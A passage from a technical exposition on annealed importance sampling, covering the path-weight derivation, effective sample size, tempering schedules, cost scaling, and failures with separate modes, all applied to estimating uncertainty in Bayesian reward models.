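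An ordinary importance weight for θ_T would need the density of θ_T at the end of a run. That density is an integral over every path that could have led there, and for most transitions nobody can compute it. Neal's solution is to weight the whole path (θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_T), whose density under the procedure is

q = p(θ₀) · M₁(θ₀ → θ₁) ⋯ M_T(θ_(T−1) → θ_T)

For each transition, define a reversed one:

R_t(θ_t → θ_(t−1)) = M_t(θ_(t−1) → θ_t) · f_t(θ_(t−1)) / f_t(θ_t)

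Because M_t leaves f_t invariant, R_t integrates to 1 over θ_(t−1), so it is a legitimate transition. Now imagine paths that begin with a perfect posterior sample θ_T and run backwards to θ₀. Their unnormalized density is

g = f_T(θ_T) · R_T(θ_T → θ_(T−1)) ⋯ R₁(θ₁ → θ₀)

Integrating over θ₀, then θ₁, and so on up to θ_(T−1) removes the reversed transitions one at a time, since each contributes a factor of 1. This leaves f_T(θ_T), which is the posterior multiplied by p(D). AIS is therefore importance sampling on the space of paths, with q as the sampling distribution and g as the target. In the weight g/q, every M_t appears on both sides and cancels:

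g/q = [f_T(θ_T) / f₀(θ₀)] · Π_t [f_t(θ_(t−1)) / f_t(θ_t)] = Π_t [f_t(θ_(t−1)) / f_(t−1)(θ_(t−1))]

The last product is the ω that the run accumulated, so the method doesn't require simulating the backward paths or evaluating M_t. The average of ω over runs is p(D), and the average of ω · a(θ_T) is p(D) times the posterior average of a. Dividing the second by the first gives the posterior average of a.

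### What has to be exact

The proof does not assume that θ_t has reached equilibrium at β_t. In the extreme case where the transitions do nothing, θ stays at θ₀, the factors multiply to p(D | θ₀), and AIS reduces to plain importance sampling. Poor transitions only make the weights more variable, so the user needs more runs. By contrast, if a Markov chain without weights stops before equilibrium, its samples are biased, and running more chains of the same length doesn't remove the bias.

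M_t does have to leave f_t exactly invariant, because otherwise R_t no longer integrates to 1 and the argument fails. SGLD, the sampler that researchers use to estimate learning coefficients, leaves f_t only roughly invariant because it follows noisy gradients and never rejects a move. The likelihoods in the weights have to be exact too. With 100,000 comparisons, if the average loss in one run is off by 0.0001 all along the path, that run's weight is off by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

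The runs can start from any distribution that the user can sample and evaluate up to a constant, as long as it covers the posterior. *Rashomon-Seeded Annealing for Robust Bayesian Inference in Factorial Designs* (2026) starts from a distribution built around a set of models chosen in advance, and that distribution's unknown constant cancels when the weights are normalized. In *Optimised Annealed Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers*, Syed, Bouchard-Côté and colleagues (2024) automatically tune the schedule to the problem while keeping the estimate of p(D) unbiased.

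### From weighted runs to an error bar

For a reward model, the quantity of interest is a reward difference. Let Δᵢ be r(x, y; θᵢ) − r(x, y′; θᵢ), where θᵢ is now the final setting of run i, and let Wᵢ = ωᵢ / Σⱼ ωⱼ be its normalized weight. The posterior mean and variance are approximately

μ = Σᵢ Wᵢ Δᵢ and s² = Σᵢ Wᵢ (Δᵢ − μ)²

Suppose four runs give these results:

| Run | Normalized weight | Reward difference |
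|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −1.0 |

The mean is 0.85 and the variance is 0.65, so the standard deviation is 0.81. The predictive probability that y wins is the weighted average of the four sigmoids, 0.68.

The same numbers also give a second standard error, the square root of Σᵢ Wᵢ² (Δᵢ − μ)², which is 0.32. It estimates how far μ may be from the true posterior mean because there were only four runs. More runs shrink this sampling error towards zero but don't shrink s, which measures how uncertain the reward remains given the data. A caution discount should use s, and users who report the sampling error by mistake will look more certain with every run they add.

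### Counting effective samples

Unequal weights make a sample worth less than its size. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace the standard measure back to a comparison of variances. The effective sample size (ESS) is N times the variance of an estimate from N direct posterior draws, divided by the variance of the weighted estimate. Neither variance is usually available, so people use an approximation:

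ESS ≈ 1 / Σᵢ Wᵢ²

The effective sample size (ESS) equals N/(1 + v), where N is the number of runs and v is the variance of the weights after scaling them to average 1. The four runs above have an ESS of 3.3. With weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the ESS would be 1.06.

A small ESS makes the reward error bar too narrow. If the weights are independent of the reward differences, the weighted variance is on average 1 − 1/ESS times the true variance. That is half the true variance at an ESS of 2, and it approaches zero as the ESS approaches 1, because nearly all the weight is then on a single setting. Dividing by 1 − 1/ESS corrects this bias, but the estimate remains noisy. For a roughly Gaussian posterior, the relative error of both s² and the caution discount is about √(2/ESS), which is 45 percent at an ESS of 10 and 6 percent at 500.

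Elvira and colleagues point out that the approximation can't fall below 1, although the true ESS is 0 when the weighted estimate has infinite variance. It also gives the same number for every quantity being estimated, while the same weighted sample can be good for one average and disastrous for another. A sample that gives an accurate reward difference for a familiar pair may give a poor estimate of the chance that a rare answer scores very badly. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) fits a curve to the largest weights to see how heavy their tail is, and treats the ESS as unreliable when the tail is so heavy that the variance of the weights would be infinite. But no formula based on the weights can account for a region that none of the runs reached, and Neal had already noted that the weights can look nearly equal while the estimates are wildly wrong.

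### A test with a known answer

Neal tried the method on a target distribution with six independent Gaussian dimensions, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. The starting distribution had mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in each dimension. Plain importance sampling would need about 2.6 million draws for each effective sample, according to Sanz-Alonso and Wang's formula.

The schedule had 200 distributions, with 40 evenly spaced up to β = 0.01 and the other 160 geometrically spaced from there to 1. At each distribution, Neal applied three Metropolis updates, with noise of standard deviation 0.05, 0.15 and 0.5, and repeated the three updates ten times. From 1,000 runs, the estimated mean of the first coordinate was 1.0064 with a standard error of 0.0050, and the true value was 1. The estimated normalizing constant was 0.000236 with a standard error of 0.000008, and the true value was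 0.000248. The weights had a variance of 1.12, so the ESS was 1,000/(1 + 1.12), or 472.

Three further tests varied the computation. In the last column, the ESS is scaled to the computing time of the first test:

| Distributions | Repeats at each | Variance of weights | ESS from 1,000 runs | ESS for equal computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 1.12 | 472 | 472 |
| 200 | 5 | 2.18 | 314 | 629 |
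| 100 | 10 | 2.72 | 269 | 538 |
| 400 | 10 | 0.461 | 684 | 342 |

Halving the number of repeats did less harm than halving the number of distributions, so it is better to spread a given number of updates over many small temperature steps than to equilibrate thoroughly at a few temperatures. Doubling the number of distributions cut the variance by more than half but wasn't worth the extra computing time. On this problem, more, shorter runs would have been the best use of computing time.

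Each run in the first test took 6,000 Metropolis updates, which makes about 12,700 updates per effective sample. If an update takes about as much computation as a draw, plain importance sampling needs some 200 times as much computation for the same result, and the gap grows quickly with the number of dimensions. But the test was easy, because the target had a single mode and the updates suited every temperature. When Neal added a second, narrower mode, very few runs reached it.

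### The marginal likelihood as a by-product

Because ω averages to p(D), the mean weight over the N runs is an unbiased estimate of the marginal likelihood. In the one-feature example, the exact marginal likelihood is close to 2^(−10,000) × 0.02, where 0.02 is the earlier Occam factor of about 1/50. The likelihood must include all its constants for the marginal likelihood estimate to be correct, though posterior averages don't need them.

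Developers could use the marginal likelihood to choose between priors. Neal compared Gaussian and heavier-tailed Cauchy priors for a linear regression with 100 observations, using 500 runs through 1,000 distributions for each prior. The estimated log marginal likelihood was −158.68 for the Gaussian prior and −158.24 for the Cauchy prior, each with a standard error of 0.04, so the marginal likelihood was estimated to be 1.55 times as high under the Cauchy prior.

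Simpler estimators of the marginal likelihood can fail badly. The harmonic mean, a popular one, needs only posterior samples. In *Estimating the model evidence*, Friel and Wyse (2011) tested it on 100 simulated observations while making the prior on their mean steadily more diffuse. The true log marginal likelihood fell by about 4.6, but the harmonic mean estimate hardly moved, even with a million posterior samples, because the posterior hardly changed. AIS responds to the prior's width because it starts from the prior.

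However, the marginal likelihood p(D) can't help choose parts of the prior that the data give no information about. In the example with thoroughness and length, p(D) is the same whether the prior variance of the length weight is 0.01 or 4, so it gives no reason to prefer either value.

### Relatives of the method

Simulated annealing moves a state through a similar sequence of temperatures, but it is used to find the lowest point of a function. It has no weights, and its final states aren't guaranteed to land in each mode with the right probability. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) presents AIS as a version of this process that uses weights to correct the result.

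Thermodynamic integration estimates the marginal likelihood from the identity log p(D) = ∫₀¹ E_β[log p(D | θ)] dβ, where E_β is the average under the distribution at β. It needs equilibrium samples at each β, and approximating the integral with a finite set of temperatures adds a systematic error.

The Jarzynski equality is essentially the AIS result in the language of physics. *A nonequilibrium equality for free energy differences* (Jarzynski, 1997) considers a system driven from one configuration to another at finite speed, which takes work W. The average of exp(−W/kT), where kT is the thermal energy, equals exp(−ΔF/kT), where ΔF is the difference in free energy. In AIS, −log ω corresponds to the work and −log p(D) to the free energy difference. Infinitely slow driving gives thermodynamic integration, and instantaneous driving gives plain importance sampling. Jarzynski also warned that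 if the work varies by much more than kT, very rare runs dominate the average. Physicists still use AIS, for instance in *Characterization of Phase Transitions with the Annealed Importance Sampling Algorithm* (2026).

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) carries all N samples forward together, discarding some with low weights and duplicating some with high weights as it goes. Dai, Heng and colleagues (2020), in *An invitation to sequential Monte Carlo samplers*, call this resampling the key difference from AIS. A common rule is to resample whenever the ESS drops below a chosen fraction of N. If that fraction is zero, SMC becomes AIS. Resampling makes all the weights equal, so the ESS formula gives N immediately afterwards, even if most of the samples are copies.

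Parallel tempering runs a chain at every temperature at once and lets the chains exchange states, so the chain at β = 1 can receive states from regions it would not reach alone. The method uses no importance weights, and its samples are reliable only after the chains have equilibrated.

### Tempering as a route and as a target

In AIS, the distributions with β below 1 are only a way of reaching the posterior, and in the limit of many runs the schedule doesn't affect the answer. Cold and hot posteriors use the same formula to define the final distribution for making predictions. Dai and colleagues mention that there can be statistical reasons for doing this, mostly related to flaws in the model. One set of AIS runs can serve both purposes, because stopping the product of factors early gives valid weights for any intermediate β. The same runs could supply the average loss at β = 1/log n that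 the learning coefficient estimator requires.

The two uses give different error bars. In the one-feature example, the posterior standard deviation of w₁ is 0.020 at β = 1 and 0.063 at β = 0.1, so stopping at 0.1 makes the interval about three times as wide. For the length weight, which the data don't inform, the standard deviation is 1 at every β. Flattening the posterior therefore adds uncertainty only about differences between answers that the data cover.

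## How the cost grows with parameters and data

Neal's test used 200 distributions in six dimensions. Whether the tempered path is computationally practical for a reward model depends on how fast the number of distributions must grow with the number of parameters and comparisons.

### Perfect moves, unequal weights

Neal assumes that every transition returns an independent, exact sample from the distribution at its β, so that the weights differ only because of the size of the temperature steps. If this were true, tempering would be unnecessary, because one transition at β = 1 would produce a posterior sample.

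With T equal steps, log ω is a sum of T independent terms, each equal to 1/T times a log-likelihood. The variance of each term shrinks like 1/T², so the variance of the sum, S, shrinks like 1/T. If the posterior consists of d independent and identical directions, each adds the same amount, and S is proportional to d/T. For large T the sum is roughly Gaussian, and the weights, scaled to average 1, have variance

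e^S − 1

The ESS of N runs is then N/e^S. Plain importance sampling gets exponentially worse as d grows, but in AIS, increasing T in proportion to d can keep S constant. Syed and colleagues reach the same expression for small steps without assuming that log ω is Gaussian, though they also assume perfect moves.

The compute needed for one effective sample is proportional to T · e^S, which is lowest when S = 1. At that point, the weight variance is 1.72 and the ESS is 37 percent of N. Moderate errors in T have little effect. Using half the optimal number of temperatures increases compute by 36 percent and using twice the optimal number increases it by 21 percent, but using a tenth increases it about 800-fold.

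### The Gaussian case

For a Gaussian posterior we can work out the required T exactly. Let the prior be standard normal in d dimensions, and let the likelihood be proportional to exp(−nκ|θ|²/2), where κ is the precision that one comparison adds in each direction. In the earlier example with 10,000 comparisons on thoroughness, κ was 0.25 and nκ was 2,500. At inverse temperature β, every direction has precision 1 + βnκ, and the variance of the log-likelihood is

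Var_β[log p(D | θ)] = (d/2) · (nκ / (1 + βnκ))²

A small step Δβ adds (Δβ)² times this variance to S. The standard deviation therefore measures how fast the distribution changes with β, and integrating it gives the length of the path, which Syed and colleagues call the global barrier:

Λ = ∫₀¹ √(d/2) · nκ / (1 + βnκ) dβ = √(d/2) · log(1 + nκ)

The best schedule gives each of the T steps the same length, Λ/T. Then S = T · (Λ/T)² = Λ²/T, and reaching S = 1 takes

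T = Λ² = (d/2) · log²(1 + nκ)

With evenly spaced β, S is instead the integral of the variance divided by T, so reaching S = 1 takes about (d/2) · nκ temperatures. The difference is large:

| Parameters | nκ | Temperatures, well spaced | Temperatures, evenly spaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2,500 | 15,700 | 640,000 |
| 512 | 250,000 | 39,500 | 64 million |
| 10 million | 2,500 | 306 million | 12.5 billion |

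A hundred times more data concentrates the likelihood, but with the right spacing this alone requires only 2.5 times as many temperatures. Each step takes a hundred times longer because it passes over a hundred times more comparisons, but ordinary training slows down by the same factor. If the likelihood's peak lies as far from the prior's centre as a typical prior draw, instead of at the centre, the first row's 15,700 becomes about 19,200.

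Adding parameters increases the computation much more. With ten million parameters, a single run takes about 306 million passes over the data, while ordinary training takes a handful. At one second per pass, that is nearly ten years. This assumes that the data narrow all ten million directions fifty-fold, which an ordinary preference dataset can't do. In a linear model, 100,000 comparisons constrain at most 100,000 directions, and narrowing each fifty-fold would take about 3 million temperatures, which is still far too many for a large model.

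Real moves also make the weights more variable than these formulas predict. For Neal's easy six-dimensional test, the same calculation with his schedule of 200 distributions gives a weight variance of about 0.6, but he measured 1.12.

### Where to put the temperatures

In the Gaussian example, the best schedule multiplies the precision by the same factor at each step:

1 + β_t · nκ = (1 + nκ)^(t/T)

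With nκ = 2,500, half of the temperatures lie below β = 0.02. Spacing the same 15,700 temperatures evenly would raise S above 40, and with any practical number of runs, a few would carry nearly all the weight. Neal similarly recommends spacing β geometrically, except near zero, for a Gaussian target and a diffuse starting distribution.

The best spacing for β depends on how the target differs from the starting distribution. Chopin, Crucinio and Korba (2023), in *A connection between Tempering and Entropic Mirror Descent*, work out three Gaussian cases. When the target is narrower than the starting distribution, β should grow exponentially, as here. When the target is wider, β should rise quickly and then slow down towards 1. When only the mean differs, even spacing is best. A target that is narrower in some directions and wider in others needs small steps at both ends. When tempering starts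 from the prior, the posterior will mostly be narrower, but a network's posterior may behave differently in different regions. *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) also uses a separate schedule for each of the three Gaussian cases, because performance depends strongly on the schedule.

Users can use the samples to set the schedule. Dai and colleagues describe the usual method for SMC, in which the program uses samples at the current β to find the next β at which the ESS of the new weights would equal a chosen fraction of N. The search takes almost no extra computation, because the likelihoods of the current samples are already available. Chopin and colleagues show that for small steps, this amounts to making each increase in β inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the log-likelihood, which is the equal-length rule from the Gaussian example. They compared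 it with a rule that measures each distribution against the final target instead of the next distribution. On a narrow Gaussian, their rule took 5 steps, while the other took 6,257 and gave a worse approximation.

An adaptive schedule can also improve greatly on a fixed one. *Efficient Sequential Monte-Carlo Samplers for Bayesian Inference* (2015) compares adaptive and evenly spaced schedules on a linear Gaussian model whose marginal likelihood is known exactly, and finds that a bad schedule can give a very poor, high-variance estimate.

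The search needs all the samples to be at the same β at once, which is natural for SMC but awkward for AIS, whose runs are independent. Syed and colleagues use rounds instead. Each round completes a set of runs, estimates the length of every step from the weights, and places the next round's temperatures at equal distances along the path. The program needs to keep only one sample and a few running totals in memory. Their GPU version was 10 to 100 times faster than a leading adaptive AIS method at the same accuracy. Dai and colleagues point out that tuning a sampler on its own samples can bias the marginal likelihood estimate. Fixing the schedule before each round avoids this problem. Their remedy is to record the tuned settings and run again with them fixed, which takes about twice the computation.

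### What resampling changes

SMC can use far fewer temperatures. If each step reduces the ESS to N/2 and resampling then equalizes the weights, each step covers a length of about 0.83. The 512-parameter example has a total length of Λ = 125, so it takes about 150 steps instead of 15,700.

The saving in total computation is much smaller, because errors accumulate over the steps. Assuming perfect moves, Dai and colleagues give the relative variance of the marginal likelihood estimate as (1 + δ/N)^T − 1, where δ is the weight variance at each step, here 1. With T = 150 steps and N = 150 samples, this is 1.7, about the same as for one AIS run with 15,700 temperatures. SMC does slightly more work, with 22,500 moves in total, but it can make 150 of them in parallel, while a single AIS run has to make its moves one after another.

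This also helps explain an apparent disagreement about how many steps are needed. Chopin and colleagues find that the number of steps should grow like √d, and confirm it in simulations with 10,000 samples. Beskos, Crisan and Jasra (2011), in *On the Stability of Sequential Monte Carlo Methods in High Dimensions*, prove that the critical number is of order d for independent, identical dimensions and evenly spaced steps. The ESS collapses if the number of steps grows more slowly than d, and approaches N if it grows faster. Their analysis keeps the number of samples fixed as d grows and resamples only a fixed number of times. The √d result assumes frequent resampling, and in Dai and colleagues' analysis the number of samples then has to grow like √d too. Either way, the total number of moves across all samples grows in proportion to d. Since each move updates d parameters, the total computation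 in Beskos and colleagues' analysis grows like d². They cite SMC runs on models with over 1,000 dimensions that took just over an hour.

Resampling looks even better for estimating posterior averages, which reward error bars require. With perfect moves, all 150 final samples would be independent draws from the posterior. In practice, resampling makes copies, and the moves have to separate them again. SMC also has to keep every sample in memory. For ten million parameters, the same calculation gives about 21,000 steps and 21,000 samples, which would take up 840 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter.

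### From d/2 to the learning coefficient

The Gaussian formula counts parameter directions that the data constrain, but many directions in a neural network are almost unconstrained. A rough calculation suggests replacing d/2 with the learning coefficient λ, which describes how the volume of well-fitting parameters shrinks.

If the volume with excess loss K(θ) below ε is proportional to ε^λ, then under the distribution at β, the quantity βnK follows a gamma distribution with shape λ. Its variance is λ, so the variance of the log-likelihood is about λ/β². The Gaussian formula gives (d/2)/β² once βnκ is large, so the two agree when λ = d/2. Integrating the standard deviation √λ/β from β = 1/n, roughly where the data start to matter, up to 1 gives

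Λ ≈ √λ · log n, and therefore T ≈ λ · log² n

With λ = 50 and 10,000 comparisons, this comes to about 4,200 temperatures, regardless of how many weights the network has. With a million comparisons, it would be about 9,500. If λ is small, even a large network might need only a manageable number of temperatures, though each one still takes at least a full pass over the data with the whole network.

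The calculation does not hold near β = 0, where the samples come from the prior and include badly wrong networks with enormous losses that the volume law does not describe. It also leaves out the multiplicity m and the noise in the labels, and it covers only one region, although the posterior can switch from one region to another as β rises.

With perfect moves, such a switch turns out to be almost free. Let p be the share of probability in the new region, and let g be the gap between the two regions' average log-likelihoods. As β rises, p grows at the rate p(1 − p) · g, and the switch contributes √(p(1 − p)) · g to the standard deviation of the log-likelihood. The extra path length is therefore at most

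∫₀¹ dp / √(p(1 − p)) = π

This holds however large the gap is. In the earlier example of two competing regions, which switch at about 55,000 comparisons, the path through the first region alone has a length of about 77. The switch would therefore raise the number of temperatures by at most about 8 percent. But a real sampler has to move between the regions, and this can be extremely slow when they are separate modes.

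### Other paths from prior to posterior

The geometric path is the standard choice, but any sequence that starts at a tractable distribution and ends at the posterior is valid. *Provable benefits of annealing for estimating normalizing constants* (Chehab, Hyvärinen and Risteski, 2023) compares several paths for exponential families, again assuming perfect sampling. Without intermediate distributions, the error grows at least exponentially with the squared distance between the starting and target parameters. With the geometric path, it grows at most in proportion to the squared distance.

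The arithmetic path mixes the two densities instead of multiplying them, using (1 − t) times the prior density plus t times the unnormalized posterior density. In its plain form, the error is again exponential. The one-feature example shows why: its marginal likelihood is about 10^−3012, so the unnormalized posterior contributes negligibly to the mixture until 1 − t is about that small, and nearly all the change happens in the last step. By contrast, multiplying the likelihood by a constant doesn't affect the geometric path.

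If the marginal likelihood is roughly known, the mixture weights can correct for it. Chehab and colleagues therefore estimate it first with the geometric path, then use that estimate to build an arithmetic path. When the start and the target barely overlap, the best arithmetic path has an error of about π²/N, no matter how far apart they are. The π appears, as before, because probability shifts from one component to another. The two-step method came close to this optimum in their tests on 50-dimensional Gaussians, which they could sample exactly. For a reward model the method would be circular, because drawing from the mixture sometimes means drawing from the posterior.

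A path can also be learned. In *Optimization of Annealed Importance Sampling Hyperparameters*, Goshtasbpour and Perez-Cruz (2022) use a neural network to correct the log density of the geometric path. The correction vanishes at both ends, so the start and the target stay the same. They train it to bring the forward runs closer to the reversed ones, and with only a few distributions it gives results comparable to those of an AIS that uses more computation. But they apply it to the hidden variables of image generators. For a reward network, the correction would have to take all the network's weights as input, and training it would require many annealing runs.

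### A bound without perfect moves

Guo, Tao and Chen (2025), in *Complexity Analysis of Normalizing Constant Estimation*, drop the assumption of perfect moves. They measure a path by how far probability has to travel through parameter space. The Wasserstein-2 distance between two distributions is the root-mean-square distance that probability has to move, under the most efficient plan, to turn one into the other. If |π̇|_θ is the speed of the path in this distance at position θ, which here runs from 0 to 1, the action is

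𝒜 = ∫₀¹ |π̇|²_θ dθ

Their first result concerns an idealized version of AIS in continuous time, in which the samples follow the gradient of the log density plus noise while the target moves. Running it for a time of 32𝒜/ε² is enough to estimate the normalizing constant within a relative error of ε with probability at least 3/4. For AIS with discrete steps, the number of gradient evaluations is, up to constants and logarithms, at most the largest of three terms. The one that usually dominates is

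d · L² · 𝒜² / ε⁴

where L limits how quickly the gradient of the log posterior density can change.

The proof assumes that the action and the posterior's average squared distance from the origin are finite. It doesn't assume that the posterior has a single peak or satisfies an isoperimetric inequality, which would rule out severe bottlenecks between regions. The samples don't have to reach equilibrium at any stage, and the proof accounts for the error of simulating the dynamics in discrete steps.

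This generality makes the bound loose. Guo and colleagues use a variant of the geometric path that multiplies the full posterior by a narrow Gaussian, which gradually widens. For a Gaussian posterior with precision L in every direction and a steady widening schedule, the action is 2d/(9L). L then cancels in the dominant term of the bound, which grows like d³ however concentrated the posterior is. With 512 parameters, this term is about 6.6 million divided by ε⁴. Guo and colleagues don't know whether their bounds are tight.

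The smoothness condition is also a problem for neural networks. In the two-weight network with reward a·b, the curvature in the direction of a at a = 0 is proportional to b². Under a Gaussian prior, b can be arbitrarily large, so no finite L limits the curvature and the bound doesn't apply.

The action of the geometric path is moderate for some targets with several modes and enormous for others. Guo and colleagues consider an equal mixture of two one-dimensional Gaussians, each with standard deviation 1, whose centres are a distance m apart. They prove that the action is at least a constant times m⁴ · e^(m²/40) once m is large enough. Going from m = 10 to m = 20 multiplies this expression by about 29,000. Late in the path, half of the probability has to cross the gap in a very short time. This switch adds almost nothing to the length Λ, whereas the action includes the distance travelled.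 But a large action doesn't prove that AIS must fail, because the results on running time are only upper bounds.

Guo and colleagues instead add noise to the target until it becomes a standard Gaussian, then follow that path backwards. The path's action is at most dL plus the posterior's average squared distance from the origin, even when the posterior has several modes. They tested four methods of this kind on a mixture of four Gaussians in two dimensions. The methods' average estimates of the normalizing constant were between 92 and 100 percent of the true value, while AIS on the geometric path averaged 20 percent, with a standard deviation of less than 0.1 percentage points. However, the intermediate densities have no formula, so the sampler has to estimate their gradients as it goes. For two of the four methods, the known bounds on the computation this requires grow exponentially with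 dimension.

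## Separate modes and misleading weights

If every move drew an exact sample from the current tempered distribution, shifting probability from one region of parameter space to another would add almost nothing to the computation a tempered path needs. But real samplers change the parameters a little at a time. If badly fitting parameters lie between two modes, a sample has to cross them while β is low, because crossing soon becomes practically impossible as β rises. At low β, the relative probabilities of the modes can be very different from those in the posterior.

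### Neal's test with two modes

Neal showed the problem by adding a second mode to the six-dimensional test target. The original mode, with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 in every dimension, holds one third of the probability. The new mode has mean −1 and standard deviation 0.05 and holds the other two thirds. The starting distribution, the 200 temperatures and the Metropolis updates stayed the same.

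Only 27 of the 1,000 runs ended in the narrow mode, which holds two thirds of the probability. To compensate, those runs received on average roughly 75 times as much weight as runs in the wide mode. The weighted estimate of the first coordinate's mean was −0.363, with a standard error of 0.107, and the true value is −1/3. But the ESS was only 35, compared with 472 for the single-mode target, so each effective sample took about 170,000 Metropolis updates instead of 12,700.

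A short calculation shows why so few runs found the larger mode. A Gaussian peak with height h and standard deviation s in each of d dimensions has a mass proportional to h · s^d. Raising the density to the power β changes the height to h^β and the standard deviation to s/√β. The narrow peak is 128 times as high as the wide one and half as wide, so

narrow mass / wide mass ≈ 128^β · (1/2)⁶ = 128^β / 64

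The narrow mode pays the full penalty for its width from the beginning, but gets the full benefit of its height only at β = 1. The ratio passes 1 when 128^β = 64, which happens at β = 6/7. At small β, the starting distribution also affects the two masses. With its effect included, the narrow mode's share develops like this:

| β | Narrow mass / wide mass | Narrow mode's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.027 | 2.7% |
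| 0.05 | 0.021 | 2.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.026 | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 15% |
| 6/7 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 67% |

Moves between the modes stop long before β reaches 6/7. On the straight line between the peaks, the target density falls to about e^(−530) of its value at the wide peak. Raised to the power β, this factor is e^(−5.3) at β = 0.01, a drop that a sampler can cross, but by β = 0.1 it is e^(−53), which is too small. If the runs stop switching modes somewhere between those two values of β, 20 to 30 of them should be in the narrow mode, and Neal counted 27.

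Neal also tried two and four times as many temperatures, with the same number of updates at each. The weights varied less among runs that ended in the same mode, but the difference in weight between the modes remained, and the number of runs that reached the narrow mode did not increase. Slower annealing lets samples keep moving between the modes until β is slightly higher, but the narrow mode's share there is still only 2 or 3 percent. Neal concluded that only a better starting distribution or a different path could improve the results.

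### A hundred runs that agree on the wrong answer

With only 100 runs, Neal would have had about a 7 percent chance of missing the narrow mode entirely. To see what a user would have concluded in that case, Neal took the first 100 runs that ended in the wide mode. They gave a mean of 0.992 with a standard error of 0.017. That mean is off by 78 standard errors, and a user could not have detected this from those 100 runs.

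The ESS also looks good, and missing most of the probability makes the sampler appear ten times as efficient. A standard error of 0.017 in a mode with standard deviation 0.1 implies an ESS of about 35 out of 100, compared with 35 out of 1,000 for the full set.

Suppose the first coordinate were the reward of one response minus the reward of another. From the 100 runs, we would estimate an average difference of 0.99, with a posterior standard deviation of about 0.1, and a 73 percent chance that annotators prefer the first response. In the true distribution, the average difference is −0.33, the standard deviation is 0.95, and the chance is 42 percent. If we reduced the reward in proportion to the variance as a caution against uncertainty, the reduction computed from the runs would be about 90 times too small.

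### Two competing solutions in a network

For a neural network, height corresponds to how well a solution fits the comparisons, and width to its learning coefficient λ. With βn in place of n, the earlier approximation for a region's log mass becomes

−βn · L(θ*) − λ · log(βn)

Suppose a reward network has two solutions, with n = 60,000 comparisons. The simpler one has λ = 10 and a loss of 0.50 per comparison. The more complex one has λ = 30 and a loss of 0.49. Then the simpler solution's lead in log mass is 20 · log(βn) − 0.01βn:

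| β | Lead of the simpler solution (log units) |
|---|---|
| 0.033 | 132 |
| 0.1 | 114 |
| 0.2 | 68 |
| 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −94 |
| 1 | −380 |

The simpler solution dominates for the first third of the path, but in the posterior the better solution has e³⁸⁰ times as much mass. Neal's narrow mode never held much less than 2 percent of the mass, so a few runs in every hundred found it. Here, even a perfectly equilibrated sample at β = 0.1 would land on the better solution with probability e^(−114), or about 10⁻⁵⁰. The better solution's share stays below one in a thousand until β is about 0.317.

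Samples would therefore have to be able to move between the two regions at β = 0.317, when the likelihood is already as strong as that from 19,000 comparisons. If every route between the regions passes through networks with a loss of 0.51, only 0.01 worse than the simpler solution, the density there is lower by a factor of e^190. All the runs would then almost certainly end in the simpler region. Their weights could be nearly equal, yet the estimated log marginal likelihood would be about 380 too low.

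The AIS guarantee still holds, because with enough runs a few would reach the better region and receive enormous weights. But this could take 10⁵⁰ runs. The two solutions differ in loss by only 0.01, so test results on familiar comparisons would look almost normal.

### Which modes matter for rewards

Most of a network's separate modes are copies of one solution with the hidden units reordered or their signs flipped. All the copies give the same rewards, so missing some of them is harmless. The marginal likelihood estimate is still correct too, because a Gaussian prior that treats all hidden units alike is equally likely to start a run near any copy, and the importance weights have the same distribution for every copy.

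Separate modes matter when they predict the same preferences for the comparisons in the dataset but score new responses differently. If thorough answers in the training data were nearly always longer, one mode might reward length and another thoroughness. The two would score a long, empty answer very differently. If the sampler finds only the mode that rewards length, that answer gets a high score and a small error bar.

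Users should therefore compare runs by their reward differences for the kinds of responses that optimization will produce, including those that resemble nothing in the dataset. Two runs in permuted copies of the same solution have completely different parameters, so comparing parameters would raise a false alarm. Comparing training losses could miss a real disagreement, because runs that disagree about a reward may have nearly the same loss.

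### Limits of geometric tempering

Unequal widths are not the only cause of trouble. Chehab, Korba and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Convergence and Limitations of Geometric Tempering for Langevin Dynamics*, study a one-dimensional target with two modes of equal width and equal mass. The sampler is Langevin dynamics, the version of SGLD with exact gradients. The starting distribution is a standard Gaussian, which coincides with one of the modes, and the other mode lies a distance m away. They prove that for m of at least 11, the total variation distance between the final samples and the target is at least

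1/20 − 16 · e^(−m²/64) · (total running time)

To converge, the sampler needs a total time of at least e^(m²/64)/320, which is about 1.6 for m = 20 and about 225 million for m = 40. This bound doesn't depend on the temperature schedule, so no choice of schedule can avoid it.

This happens because of where the starting distribution is centred. Multiplying out the densities shows that once β is above one half, the far mode's mass relative to the near one is roughly e^(−β(1−β)m²/2). For m = 20, this ratio is only about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ at β = 0.9, although the two masses are equal at β = 1. In a reward model with a Gaussian prior centred on zero, the prior can likewise suppress an unusually large-weight solution for most of the path, even if that solution has substantial posterior mass.

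A second theorem concerns a target with one mode, an equal mixture of a Gaussian at m and a nearly flat distribution from −m to 2m. Without tempering, Langevin dynamics converges to this target reasonably quickly, in a time that grows at most like m³. Tempering makes the problem harder because multiplying the flat part by the Gaussian starting density creates a new bump near zero. The intermediate distributions then have two modes, although neither end of the path does. Chehab and colleagues prove that the samples stay far from the target until β is nearly 1, unless the running time is exponentially long. With m = 100, the samples at β = 0.9 are still about a fifth away from the target in total variation unless the running time exceeds roughly 4 × 10¹⁴. The bound doesn't apply at β = 1, where the samples can still converge at the untempered speed, but the time spent on tempering is wasted.

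Both theorems describe unweighted samples, so they don't directly apply to AIS. In Neal's test, only 2.7 percent of the unweighted runs were in a mode that should have held 67 percent, yet weighting them still gave the right answer. But weights can correct a mode's share only if at least one run has reached that mode.

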